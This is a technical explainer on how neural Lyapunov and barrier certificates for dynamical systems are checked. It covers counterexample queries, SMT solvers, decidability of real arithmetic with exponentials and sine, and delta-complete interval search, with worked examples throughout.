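# Checking neural Lyapunov and barrier certificates over the real numbers

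## What a Lyapunov or barrier certificate claims and what a checker is asked

A dynamical system is a state together with a rule for how the state changes. The state x is a list of n real numbers, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. The rule is a differential equation x' = f(x), where the vector field f gives the rate of change at every state. If a controller steers the system, f includes the controller's formula. A trajectory is a solution x(t) from some starting state. An equilibrium is a state at which f is zero, so a trajectory that starts there stays there. By convention, the equilibrium of interest is at the origin.

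Control engineers mostly want to know whether such a system is stable (the state returns to equilibrium after a push) and whether it is safe (the state never enters a set it must avoid). Both questions concern infinitely many trajectories over unlimited time, and for most nonlinear systems nobody can write the trajectories down. Lyapunov functions, for stability, and barrier functions, for safety, depend only on the state. If they satisfy certain inequalities at each state, the claim about trajectories follows. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as replacing a trajectory-level condition with a pointwise one.

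Finding a suitable function is hard, and researchers now train neural networks as candidates. A trained network becomes a certificate only when a separate program, the checker, proves that it satisfies the inequalities at every real-valued state in a stated region. In complexity theory, "certificate" means something quick to check, but Wang and colleagues warn that safety certificates are not guaranteed to be.

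### Stability and safety

*Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives the standard two-part definition of stability. The origin is stable in the sense of Lyapunov if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of the origin stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, all trajectories that start close enough converge to it.

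An equilibrium can attract every nearby trajectory and still fail the ε-δ requirement for stability. Dahleh and colleagues give an example in polar coordinates, r' = r(1 - r) and θ' = sin^2(θ/2), in which every trajectory except the one resting at the origin converges to the point r = 1, θ = 0. A trajectory that starts on the unit circle at a small positive θ must travel around the whole circle before it returns to that point. The point is therefore unstable, because a trajectory can start arbitrarily close to it and still move a full diameter away.

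A system is safe if no trajectory from a given set of initial states ever reaches a given set of unsafe states. The usual way to prove this for unlimited time is to find a forward invariant set, which no trajectory starting inside it ever leaves. If this set contains all the initial states and none of the unsafe ones, the system is safe.

### The Lyapunov conditions

A continuously differentiable function V is a Lyapunov function on a region D around the origin if

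- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in D,
- ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every x in D except the origin.

The product ∇V(x) · f(x) is the Lie derivative of V. By the chain rule, it equals the rate at which V changes along a trajectory as the trajectory passes through x. It depends only on x, so computing it doesn't require solving the differential equation.

Dahleh and colleagues give a full proof that inequalities at single states determine where a trajectory goes. Let m be the smallest value of V on a sphere of radius ε around the origin, inside D. Since V is continuous and positive on the sphere, m is positive. V is close to zero near the origin, so V < m throughout some smaller ball of radius δ. A trajectory that starts in this ball starts with V below m, and V never rises along it, so it never reaches the sphere, where V is at least m. This proves stability. For convergence, V falls along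 the trajectory and cannot go below zero, so it approaches a limit. Suppose the limit were positive. The trajectory would then stay out of some tiny ball around the origin, and on the closed shell between that ball and the sphere the Lie derivative has a negative maximum, -γ. V would drop by at least γ per unit of time forever and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So the limit is zero, and the state goes to the origin.

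The strict inequality matters for convergence. The total energy of a frictionless pendulum has a Lie derivative of exactly zero, which proves stability, but the pendulum swings forever instead of converging.

The theorem guarantees convergence only from some neighbourhood of the origin, of unknown size. A sublevel set, the set of states where V(x) ≤ c for a chosen number c, gives a definite region. If the Lyapunov conditions hold on the whole of a bounded sublevel set, then V is falling at every state on its edge, where V = c, so no trajectory can cross outwards. The set is therefore forward invariant, and every trajectory in it converges to the origin. This places it inside the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which trajectories converge. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) treats this guarantee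 as a separate certificate, because an engineer usually needs particular starting states to lie inside the sublevel set. Proving the inequalities on a box of states does not give the same guarantee, since a trajectory may leave the box while V is still falling.

### The barrier conditions

A continuously differentiable function B is a barrier function if

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every initial state,
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state,
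- ∇B(x) · f(x) > 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

Many authors, Edwards and colleagues among them, use the opposite sign; replacing B with -B converts one convention into the other.

The argument from points to trajectories is shorter than Lyapunov's. Suppose a trajectory starts with B ≥ 0 and later has B < 0. Since B changes continuously along the trajectory, there is a last moment before then at which B is non-negative, and B is exactly zero at that moment. But B is rising wherever it is zero, so it is also positive just afterwards, which is a contradiction. Hence no trajectory gets from B ≥ 0 to B < 0, which means that the set where B ≥ 0 is forward invariant. A barrier function needs its Lie derivative to have the right sign only on the surface B = 0, whereas a Lyapunov function needs this throughout a region.

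The last condition can be relaxed to "at least zero" if the gradient of B is also non-zero wherever B is zero. Wang and colleagues derive this version from Nagumo's theorem, by which a closed set is invariant exactly when the vector field on its boundary is tangent to the set or points into it. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) shows that the relaxed condition can fail without the gradient assumption, using the example x' = -1 and B(x) = x^3. The only state with B = 0 is x = 0, where the gradient 3x^2 vanishes and the Lie derivative is therefore zero. The relaxed condition holds, but every trajectory that starts at a positive x passes through zero into B < 0. The strict condition rejects this B because the Lie derivative at x = 0 is not positive.

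An alternative is to require an inequality on the whole region instead of the surface, for instance ∇B(x) · f(x) ≥ -αB(x) with some α > 0. Along a trajectory, e^(αt) B(x(t)) then never decreases, so B(x(t)) ≥ e^(-αt) B(x(0)), and a B that starts non-negative stays non-negative. No assumption about the gradient is necessary. For B = x^3 and x' = -1, the inequality fails at every x between 0 and 3/α, as it should. Konda and colleagues show that φ(B) can replace αB on the right-hand side exactly when the scalar equation w' = -φ(w), started at zero, has no solution that becomes negative. The whole-region condition also constrains B far from the surface, which can rule out candidates that the surface condition would admit.

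### Two small examples

The cubic example is the one-dimensional system x' = -x + x^3, which Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, uses to teach regions of attraction. It has equilibria at 0, 1 and -1. With V = x^2 the gradient is 2x, so the Lie derivative is

2x(-x + x^3) = -2x^2(1 - x^2).

This is negative for 0 < |x| < 1, zero at the three equilibria and positive for |x| > 1. For any c < 1 the sublevel set x^2 ≤ c is an interval on which all the Lyapunov conditions hold, and together these intervals fill (-1, 1). The true region of attraction is no larger, because a trajectory that starts at 1 or -1 stays there and one that starts beyond them moves away from the origin. Solving the equation for x^2 shows that a trajectory from x = 2 reaches infinity at about t = 0.14. Here V = x^2 gives the exact region of attraction, which rarely happens in larger examples.

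The rotation example has two state variables:

x1' = -0.1 x1 + x2,
x2' = -x1 - 0.1 x2.

With V = x1^2 + x2^2, the Lie derivative is 2x1(-0.1 x1 + x2) + 2x2(-x1 - 0.1 x2). The cross terms cancel, which leaves -0.2(x1^2 + x2^2), or -0.2V. V therefore decays like e^(-0.2t) from every starting state, so the region of attraction is the whole plane. Trajectories are spirals that lose a little under half their radius per turn. The eigenvalue test for linear systems also shows asymptotic stability, because the system's matrix has eigenvalues -0.1 ± i, whose real parts are negative.

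The same system has the barrier B = 2 - x1^2 - x2^2 when the initial states are the disc of radius 1 around the origin and the unsafe states are all points at distance 2 or more from it. B is at least 1 on the initial disc and at most -2 on the unsafe set. On the circle where B = 0, its Lie derivative is 0.2 times 2, or 0.4, which is positive.

### Neural candidates, and why samples do not settle the matter

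Each hidden layer of a feed-forward neural network takes the previous layer's vector z, computes Wz + b with a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, and applies a fixed activation function σ to every entry. The last layer is a weighted sum. The two activations that matter most here are tanh, which is smooth and takes values between -1 and 1, and ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Even tiny networks can serve as candidates in the cubic example. The function |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), a network with two neurons, and tanh(x)^2 is the square of a single tanh neuron.

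The network's gradient enters the Lie derivative through the chain rule. For a candidate with one hidden layer, V(x) = Σ a_j σ(w_j · x + b_j) + c, the Lie derivative is

Σ a_j σ'(w_j · x + b_j) (w_j · f(x)).

The checker must therefore handle a formula that multiplies the weights, the derivative of the activation and the vector field, and each further layer adds another factor. For tanh(x)^2 in the cubic example, the result is 2 tanh(x)(1 - tanh(x)^2)(-x + x^3), which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1, as it is for x^2, but the expression is more complicated. The derivative of ReLU is 0 or 1 except at the kink, where it does not exist, so the method in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) checks the inside of each linear piece separately from the places where pieces meet.

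Edwards and colleagues train the network on a finite set of sampled states, adjusting its weights to reduce a penalty that grows when a sampled state violates a condition. Hardly any samples fall exactly on the surface B = 0, so for barriers they penalise violations in a thin band around it. A training run that ends with no violations establishes only that the inequalities hold at the sampled states.

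It has established nothing about the states in between, and the cubic example shows how little it takes to hide a violation there. Start from V = x^2 and add twice a small "hat" made of three ReLU neurons,

ReLU(x - a) - 2 ReLU(x - a - h) + ReLU(x - a - 2h).

The hat is zero outside the interval from a to a + 2h, rises with slope 1 to height h, and then falls with slope -1. With a = 0.3, the slope of the new V on the downward side is about 0.6 - 2 = -1.4, while x' is about -0.27, so the Lie derivative is about +0.38 and the decrease condition fails. As h shrinks, the new V approaches x^2, but the violation stays at about +0.38 on a narrower interval. When h is one ten-millionth, a million evenly spaced samples of [-1, 1] can all miss that interval.

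Samples can contribute to a proof if something else limits how much the function can vary between them. Tedrake mentions smoothness assumptions for this purpose. If the Lie derivative changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state lies within r of a sample, then values below -Lr at all the samples prove that the derivative is negative everywhere. This proof depends on the bound L, which must also be proved.

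In practice, sampling is a quick first filter. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tests each proposed barrier on 5,000 states and discards it at the first violation, so only barriers that pass go to the formal check, which takes more computation.

### The counterexample query

Most checkers look for a violation and try to show that there is none. A condition of the form "every x that satisfies P also satisfies Q" fails exactly when some x satisfies P and violates Q. The statement that such an x exists is the counterexample query. Each certificate condition has its own:

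| Condition to prove | Counterexample query |
|---|---|
| V(x) > 0 on D, except at the origin | Is there an x ≠ 0 in D with V(x) ≤ 0? |
| ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 on D, except at the origin | Is there an x ≠ 0 in D with ∇V(x) · f(x) ≥ 0? |
| B(x) ≥ 0 on the initial states | Is there an initial x with B(x) < 0? |
| B(x) < 0 on the unsafe states | Is there an unsafe x with B(x) ≥ 0? |
| ∇B(x) · f(x) > 0 where B(x) = 0 | Is there an x with B(x) = 0 and ∇B(x) · f(x) ≤ 0? |

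The remaining condition, V(0) = 0, takes a single evaluation.

The query usually goes to an SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that searches for values of the variables that make a logical formula true. Four outcomes are possible:

- unsat: the query has no solution, so the inequality holds on the whole region;
- sat: the query has a solution, a state at which the candidate violates the inequality;
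- delta-sat: a slightly loosened query has a solution, which leaves the original query open;
- timeout: the solver ran out of time, and nothing follows.

In the cubic example with V = x^2, the decrease query on -0.9 ≤ x ≤ 0.9 is unsat, because the Lie derivative, -2x^2(1 - x^2), is nonnegative at a nonzero x only if x^2 ≥ 1. On -2 ≤ x ≤ 2 the query is sat, and one solution is x = 1.5, where the Lie derivative is 5.625. Checkers that work differently have similar outputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) poses the task as proving F(x) > 0 on a box. Its tool computes bounds on F and reports "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

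A sat answer means the candidate fails, but the system may still be stable. For example, the damped pendulum comes to rest, but its energy fails the strict decrease condition because friction removes no energy in states where the velocity is zero. A checker would correctly return such a state as a counterexample. For the same pendulum, Dahleh and colleagues give a different function, whose Lie derivative is strictly negative near the origin.

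A timeout gives even less information. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) study a two-dimensional system with a controller and the barrier B = 1 - x1^2 - x2^2. SMT solvers quickly proved that the controller respects its limits and that B has the right sign on the initial and unsafe sets. The condition on the circle B = 0 contains a cosine, and the only solver in their set that accepted it hit the 30-second limit. They later proved that the condition holds by a comfortable margin, with a Lie derivative of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

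### Soundness and completeness

A checker is sound if it never returns unsat for a query that has a solution. It is complete if it always reaches the correct answer in finite time, so it eventually proves every inequality that holds. A checker can be sound without being complete. For example, a program that prints "unknown" for every input is sound because it never returns unsat.

Soundness is the property that matters most for certificates, and Cao and colleagues point out that it has two layers. The checker must be right that the candidate satisfies the conditions, and the conditions must imply stability or safety. In the example x' = -1 with B = x^3, the first requirement can hold while the second fails. Let the initial states be x ≥ 1 and the unsafe states x ≤ -1, and suppose the surface condition uses "at least zero" without the assumption about the gradient. The solver then correctly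 returns unsat for every query, but every trajectory from an initial state reaches the unsafe set.

Incompleteness in a checker is less harmful than unsoundness, because it can waste time or lose a valid certificate but does not make the checker accept a false one. Edwards and colleagues use the solver dReal in a loop that trains a candidate, checks it, and retrains on any counterexample. dReal can return spurious counterexamples, which are states that violate only the loosened version of a condition, so the loop may run forever even after it has found a valid candidate.

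## Which certificate formulas can be decided exactly

Whether a checker can be both sound and complete depends on the functions in the counterexample query, which come from the vector field f and the network's activations.

| Functions in the query | Does an algorithm exist that always answers correctly? |
|---|---|
| Polynomials, ReLU, absolute value | Yes |
| Polynomials and the exponential (tanh, sigmoid) | Yes, if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
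| Polynomials and sine, with unbounded variables | No |

### Polynomials and ReLU

If f and all the activations are polynomials, then V, B and their Lie derivatives are polynomials too. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers.

Polynomial formulas in one variable can be decided exactly because a non-zero polynomial has finitely many real roots and keeps its sign between neighbouring roots. One test point therefore determines the sign on each interval. In the cubic example with V = x^2, the Lie derivative -2x^2(1 - x^2) has roots at -1, 0 and 1. Only the root at 0 lies in the region -0.9 ≤ x ≤ 0.9, which leaves one interval to test on each side. The Lie derivative is about -0.32 at both x = -0.45 and x = 0.45, so it is negative at every non-zero state in the region and the decrease query is unsat.

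In 1975 George Collins introduced cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which handles several variables by eliminating them one at a time. At each step it computes polynomials in the remaining variables, whose roots mark where the roots in the eliminated variable appear, merge or cross.

The barrier B = 2 - x1^2 - x2^2 from the rotation example illustrates the method. A violation would be a state where B = 0 and the Lie derivative, 0.2(x1^2 + x2^2), is at most zero. Eliminating x2 leaves three special values of x1: ±√2, beyond which the circle B = 0 has no points, and 0, the only x1 at which the Lie derivative has a root. These values split the x1-axis into four intervals and three single points. The algorithm takes one x1 from each piece and solves for x2. At x1 = 1, for instance, B = 0 gives x2 = ±1, where the Lie derivative is 0.4. Every other solution of B = 0 also gives 0.4, so the query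 is unsat. The algorithm avoids rounding errors by storing √2 as "the root of x^2 - 2 between 1 and 2".

The worst-case running time of Collins's method is doubly exponential in the number of variables. Each elimination compares polynomials in pairs and can roughly square their number, so ten polynomials in four variables can become a hundred million in one variable. Checking for a counterexample only requires deciding whether a solution exists. Theorists know singly exponential algorithms for this problem, but practical solvers still build on Collins's method.

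ReLU can be expressed in polynomial arithmetic, because y = ReLU(z) means "z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z < 0 and y = 0". On an activation region, where every neuron stays either on or off, the network is affine and its gradient is constant. The Lie derivative there is a polynomial of at most the same degree as f. For |x| in the cubic example, the decrease query splits into two cases, -x + x^3 ≥ 0 for some x in (0, 0.9] and x - x^3 ≥ 0 for some x in [-0.9, 0). Neither has a solution. |x| is not differentiable at the origin, but the query excludes that point. A network with k neurons has up to 2^k on-off combinations, although many of them do not occur at any state.

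### Small polynomial networks checked exactly

Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, chose their networks so that the SMT solver Z3 could check them exactly. Each hidden neuron squares its input and has no bias, so V(0) = 0. Before retraining on a counterexample, their program adds 20 random points near it to the samples, because retraining on the counterexample alone often led to a long sequence of others nearby.

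Their main test system is x' = -x + xy, y' = -y. Its origin attracts every trajectory, but no polynomial Lyapunov function works on the whole plane. A short calculation shows why a larger region makes the search harder. For V = ax^2 + by^2 the Lie derivative is

-2ax^2(1 - y) - 2by^2.

The first term is positive when y > 1 and x is non-zero, and the second must outweigh it. On a disc of radius γ this requires b/a to be about γ^2/4, which is 2,500 for radius 100 and 62,500 for radius 500.

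A one-layer network with 50 neurons succeeded at radius 500 in 12 seconds, including 1.3 seconds in Z3. One with 200 neurons took 372 seconds in total. Of the five two-layer networks, four timed out at radius 100 and all five timed out at radius 200.

These checks are easier than the neuron counts suggest. In two variables, a single layer of squaring neurons without biases multiplies out to ax^2 + bxy + cy^2, which has three coefficients whether the network has 2 neurons or 200. Two neurons can already represent every non-negative function of this form, so the two-neuron network's timeout at radius 500 looks like a failure of training, although Abate and colleagues suggest that a small network may lack the flexibility for a large region. Adding a second layer affects the solver more than adding neurons does, because it raises the degree of V from 2 to 4 and that of the Lie derivative from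 3 to 5.

Z3 checked both of their three-dimensional systems out to a radius of 1,000. It took 0.29 seconds for the system whose highest-degree term is xy^2 and 33 seconds for the one with xy^3. Degree probably also explains much of this difference.

The coefficients also affect whether the solver finishes in time. SOSTOOLS, an older numerical package for polynomial Lyapunov functions, produced badly scaled coefficients, and Z3 timed out on its results for two of the four systems. Edwards and colleagues round a trained network's coefficients before the check. The proof still holds because the solver checks the rounded function, which is also the one the user keeps.

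### Exponentials and sine

Tanh and sigmoid can both be written using exponentials: tanh(x) = (e^(2x) - 1)/(e^(2x) + 1), and the sigmoid is 1/(1 + e^(-x)). A query about a tanh network with polynomial dynamics therefore combines polynomials with exponentials.

The difficulty is that an exact procedure must sometimes determine whether a number is exactly zero or only very small. Computing more digits can never prove that a number is zero, although it will eventually show that a non-zero number is not. For roots of polynomials with rational coefficients, mathematicians have bounds on how small a non-zero result can be, so computing enough digits determines whether the result is zero. They have no such general bound when exponentials are involved.

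Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that if Schanuel's conjecture is true, an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers built from polynomials and the exponential function. Roughly, the conjecture states that exponentials satisfy no polynomial relations except those that follow from the rule e^(a+b) = e^a e^b. Without a proof of the conjecture, nobody can guarantee that the algorithm always stops.

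Adding sine makes the problem undecidable. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer, a formula with sine can express that a polynomial equation has an integer solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial equation. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) point out in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* that the problem is undecidable even for formulas that only state that a solution exists, which is the form of a counterexample query.

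Certificate queries usually concern a bounded region, which contains only finitely many integers, so this construction does not apply to them directly. However, Gao and colleagues show that bounding the variables is not enough to make the problem decidable for the class of all functions that a computer can approximate to any accuracy. The inequalities must also be loosened slightly.

Some trigonometric systems can be rewritten exactly as polynomial systems. For a pendulum with angle θ and speed ω, introduce s = sin θ and c = cos θ as state variables. Then s' = cω, c' = -sω and s^2 + c^2 = 1, so the dynamics are polynomial, with one more variable. This works for the pendulum's energy, which depends on θ only through cos θ, but it fails for a network that takes θ itself as an input, because the query then contains both θ and sin θ.

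### What the solvers accept

Z3 and Yices, an SMT solver from SRI International, both reason about polynomials over the reals and have no decision procedure for exponentials or sine. Z3's procedure, nlsat, picks values for the variables one at a time instead of building the whole decomposition in advance. When no value is left for the next variable, it applies Collins's elimination only to the polynomials that caused the conflict, which rules out a whole cell of values at once. In *nlsat_solver.h*, a file of Z3's source code, de Moura (2012) describes the procedure as complete for nonlinear real arithmetic. A complete procedure can still take too long to be practical, as with the two-layer networks.

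According to its *Theory Reference*, the SMT solver cvc5 accepts more functions, including π, the square root, the exponential, sine, cosine and tangent. No complete method is available for these, so cvc5 replaces them with approximations that it refines as needed.

The last candidate in the cubic example, tanh(x)^2, shows how this kind of argument can succeed. Put a new variable t in place of tanh(x). The decrease query on -0.9 ≤ x ≤ 0.9 then asks for a non-zero x with

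2t(1 - t^2)(-x + x^3) ≥ 0.

If t can be any number, x = 0.5 and t = -0.5 is a solution, but it is spurious because tanh(0.5) is positive. The polynomial query becomes unsat once we add the facts that tanh(x) has the same sign as x for non-zero x and lies strictly between -1 and 1. The original query is then also unsat, because any solution to it would also solve the polynomial query. For exponentials and sine, a solver can add facts such as tangent lines near each spurious solution. An unsat answer reached this way is sound, but the refinement may never end.

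dReal accepts polynomials, exponentials and trigonometric functions together, which covers most neural candidates. In exchange, it can answer delta-sat but never sat.

### How Fossil uses them

Fossil is a software tool that runs the loop of training and checking. The user chooses Z3, dReal or cvc5 as the solver in a configuration file. The examples in *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) follow the classification above, pairing Z3 with squaring neurons and dReal with a network that contains sigmoids. The dReal example also excludes a disc of radius 0.01 around the origin from the region, a step that Z3 does not require.

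In their first example, Edwards and colleagues use a network that cannot satisfy their strict decrease condition, whatever its weights. The system is x0' = x1 - x0^3, x1' = -x0, the region is the unit disc, and the network has one layer of five squaring neurons. Without biases, any such network expands to V = a x0^2 + b x0 x1 + c x1^2. On the line x0 = 0, the Lie derivative of V is b x1^2, so b must be negative. On the line x1 = 0, it is -2a x0^4 - b x0^2, which is positive close to the origin when b is negative. The system does have a polynomial Lyapunov function of degree 4 on the unit disc, for example x0^2 + x1^2 - x0 x1^3/2.

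Their benchmarks show what the loop could handle in 2023. They ran each one ten times and averaged the time, including training, over the successful runs:

| Property | State variables | Hidden neurons | Mean time | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 3 | 10, squaring | 0.45 s | 100% |
| Region of attraction, with a trained controller | 3 | 8, squaring | 42 s | 100% |
| Safety, with a trained controller | 3 | 15, tanh | 12 s | 90% |
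| Safety | 8 | 10, linear | 124 s | 70% |

In the region-of-attraction benchmark, training took 0.03 of the 42 seconds, and the solver took nearly all the rest. Eight is also the highest dimension reported in the journal version of *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2025), which identifies the SMT solvers as the limit on scale. The eight-variable result is weaker evidence about neural certificates than it appears, because it uses a network with linear activations, which is an affine function.

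Checking most smooth networks, and most networks that take an angle as input, therefore requires a different question, one that an algorithm can always answer. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) gives a procedure that returns either unsat or delta-sat, and proves that on a bounded region it always stops with a correct answer, even when the query contains exponentials and sines.

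## How a delta-complete solver searches a box

Gao and colleagues call a procedure delta-complete if it always stops and correctly returns either unsat or delta-sat. They call this task the bounded delta-SMT problem.

### The query and its two permitted answers

Gao and colleagues first rewrite every query in a standard form:

∃x in a box: (f11(x) = 0 or f12(x) = 0 or ...) and (f21(x) = 0 or ...) and ...

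The box gives each variable a bounded interval. An inequality g(x) ≥ 0 becomes the equation g(x) - v = 0, where v is a new variable that ranges from 0 to some number above the maximum of g on the box. For a strict inequality, v must be greater than 0.

The solver accepts any function that a computer can approximate to any requested accuracy, including polynomials, exponentials, sine, maximum and their compositions. Tanh and ReLU both qualify. All such functions are continuous, which excludes the derivative of ReLU because it jumps from 0 to 1. A query about a ReLU network's Lie derivative must therefore again treat each activation region as a separate case.

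For a positive number δ, the delta-weakening replaces each equation f(x) = 0 with |f(x)| ≤ δ. An inequality g(x) ≥ 0 becomes g(x) ≥ -δ. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) also weakens g(x) > 0 to g(x) ≥ -δ, since the difference between strict and non-strict inequalities no longer matters once the constraint is loosened.

Unsat is correct when the original query has no solution, and delta-sat is correct when the weakened query has one. Sometimes both are correct, and the procedure may then return either. In the cubic example with V = x^2 on the region 0.03 ≤ x ≤ 0.9, the query is whether the Lie derivative -2x^2 + 2x^4 can be non-negative. Its largest value is about -0.0018, at x = 0.03, so unsat is correct for every δ. With δ = 0.001, delta-sat would be wrong, because the Lie derivative never reaches -0.001. With δ = 0.01,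 delta-sat is also correct, and a solver may return it even though the decrease condition holds.

### Why such a procedure exists

The proof that Gao and colleagues give is itself an algorithm, though a very slow one. For a single equation f(x) = 0, it works as follows:

1. Find a distance ε such that f changes by less than δ/4 between any two points of the box closer than ε.
2. Lay a finite grid over the box so that every point is within ε of a grid point.
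3. Compute f at each grid point with an error below δ/8, and check whether the computed value is between -δ/2 and δ/2.

If some grid point passes the check, |f| is below 5δ/8 there, so the weakened query has a solution. If none passes, |f| is at least 3δ/8 at every grid point. Every point of the box is within ε of a grid point, so |f| is at least 3δ/8 - δ/4 = δ/8 throughout the box. So f is never zero there, and the algorithm returns unsat. With several equations, the algorithm evaluates the whole and-or formula at each grid point, and the same error bounds apply.

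This is a proof from samples plus a smoothness bound, as described earlier, and it requires many samples. In the cubic example, the slope of the Lie derivative is at most about 2.2 on the region, so δ = 0.001 requires a spacing of about 0.0001 and nearly 8,000 grid points. A square region of the same width needs about 60 million points at that spacing.

The proof uses boundedness twice. A continuous function on a closed, bounded region has a single ε that works everywhere, but x^2 on the whole real line has no such ε because it becomes steeper without limit. Boundedness also makes the grid finite.

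The bound on the variables is necessary for this whole class of functions. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* shows this with a number a that is zero if a given program runs forever and positive if it eventually halts. A computer can approximate a to any accuracy by running the program for long enough. On the whole real line, the equation ax = 1 has a solution exactly when a is not zero, and loosening the equation by a small δ does not change this. A delta-complete procedure for unbounded variables could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible. If x is at most 1,000, the equation has no solution when a is very small, just as when a = 0, so the procedure need not distinguish the two cases.

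Another proof in the same paper makes the role of δ clearer. For the query "is g(x) ≥ 0 somewhere in the box?", let M be the maximum of g on the box. The query has a solution exactly when M ≥ 0. A computer can approximate M as closely as required, but if M = 0, no approximation is precise enough to show whether M ≥ 0. With the loosened query, an approximation within δ/4 is enough. If the approximation is at least -δ/2, then M is above -δ and delta-sat is correct. If it is lower, M is negative and unsat is correct.

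### How hard the problem is

Gao and colleagues prove that the bounded delta-SMT problem is NP-complete for queries built from a fixed, finite set of functions such as addition, multiplication, exponential and sine. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the proposed solution is a grid point, which takes few digits to write down even when the grid is enormous. The problem is also as hard as any in NP, because every Boolean satisfiability problem can be written in this form, with "true" and "false" represented by values too far apart to be confused when δ is small. All known algorithms for NP-complete problems need exponential time in the worst case.

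If the query also contains solutions of differential equations with Lipschitz right-hand sides, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Lipschitz means the right-hand side changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two states. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. This harder case does not arise for Lyapunov and barrier queries, because the Lie derivative uses the vector field and not its trajectories.

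The NP result does not describe how the difficulty grows as layers are added to a neural network. A deep network is a long chain of composed functions, and Gao and colleagues note that evaluating such a chain can take exponential time, even if each function is linear. Their theorem avoids this problem by treating each composition as a single function that is already quick to evaluate.

### Bounding a formula on a whole box

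Practical solvers use boxes instead of a grid, and interval arithmetic to bound a function on a whole box at once. The basic rules are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d],
[a, b] · [c, d] = [smallest, largest] of ac, ad, bc and bd.

The solver can bound an increasing function on an interval by evaluating it at the two ends, so tanh maps [a, b] to [tanh(a), tanh(b)]. For sine, the solver must also check whether a peak or trough lies inside the interval. The solver applies these rules to a formula one operation at a time and gets an interval that contains every value the formula takes on the box. This interval may also contain values that the formula never takes there.

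Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so the ends of these intervals are usually inexact. Outward rounding keeps the result correct by rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. With three decimal places, for example, [1/3, 2/3] becomes [0.333, 0.667]. If the upper end is negative after rounding, the function is negative on the whole box. Rounding can widen an interval that just misses zero so that it includes zero. The solver then has more work to do, but it does not return a false unsat. This assumes that the software computes correct bounds for tanh and the exponential.

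In a tanh layer, the solver computes an interval for each neuron's weighted sum and then applies tanh to both ends. If the neuron's output t lies in [-0.2, 0.5], then t^2 lies in [0, 0.25], and the derivative of tanh at that neuron, 1 - t^2, lies in [0.75, 1].

In the cubic example, a single interval evaluation proves that the candidate tanh(x)^2 has a negative Lie derivative for all x in [0.03, 0.9]. The derivative is 2 tanh(x)(1 - tanh(x)^2)(-x + x^3). On this region, tanh(x) lies in about [0.030, 0.716] and 1 - tanh(x)^2 in about [0.487, 0.999]. The last factor, written as -x(1 - x^2), lies in about [-0.899, -0.0057], so the product lies in about [-1.29, -0.0002]. Unlike cvc5, the solver doesn't need to find facts about tanh and add them to the query.

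### The search, step by step

A query usually mixes "and" with "or", but interval methods work best on a list of constraints that must all hold. The solver therefore has two parts. A SAT solver, a program for logical formulas, treats each constraint as simply true or false and picks a set that would make the whole query true. Interval constraint propagation then searches for a state that satisfies every constraint in the set. If there is none, the SAT solver picks another set, and the answer is unsat when no sets are left. If the region in the cubic example is "-0.9 ≤ x ≤ -0.03 or 0.03 ≤ x ≤ 0.9", the SAT solver picks one side of the origin and then the other.

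For each set of constraints, the interval search keeps a stack of boxes that starts with the whole region:

1. Take a box from the stack. If the stack is empty, this set of constraints has no solution.
2. Prune the box with each constraint in turn until none of them shrinks it further.
3. If nothing is left of the box, return to step 1.
4. Compute the interval of each f on the remaining box. If any of these intervals is δ wide or wider, halve the box along one variable, put both halves on the stack and return to step 1.
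5. Otherwise stop and return delta-sat, with the box.

Gao and colleagues illustrate pruning with the constraint x - y^2 = 0, where x is in [1, 2] and y is in [0, 4]. When y is in [2, 4], interval arithmetic puts x - y^2 in [-15, -2]. This interval doesn't contain zero, so the solver can cut y to [0, 2] without losing a solution. Further pruning can bring y close to [1, 1.42], since y must be the square root of x.

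They also prove that the search is delta-complete exactly when the pruning rule meets three conditions:

- It never enlarges a box. Otherwise the search might not end.
- It never removes a solution. Otherwise unsat could be wrong, as it would be with a rule that empties every box.
- If it leaves a non-empty box, the interval of f on that box contains zero. Otherwise delta-sat could be wrong. For example, if a rule shrank [-1, 1] to the single point x = 1 for the constraint x^2 + 1 = 0, the search would return delta-sat at a point where the left side is 2.

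The stopping test in step 4 comes from a later version of the algorithm. The 2012 version stopped when the box was narrower than a threshold, chosen so that f varies by less than δ across the box. But the computed interval of f can be wider than its true range, and can contain zero for that reason alone. For example, f(x) = 1000x - 1000x + 0.5 equals 0.5 everywhere, so the threshold could be large. On the box [0, 0.01], interval arithmetic gives [-9.5, 10.5], which contains zero, so the search could return delta-sat although f is never near zero.

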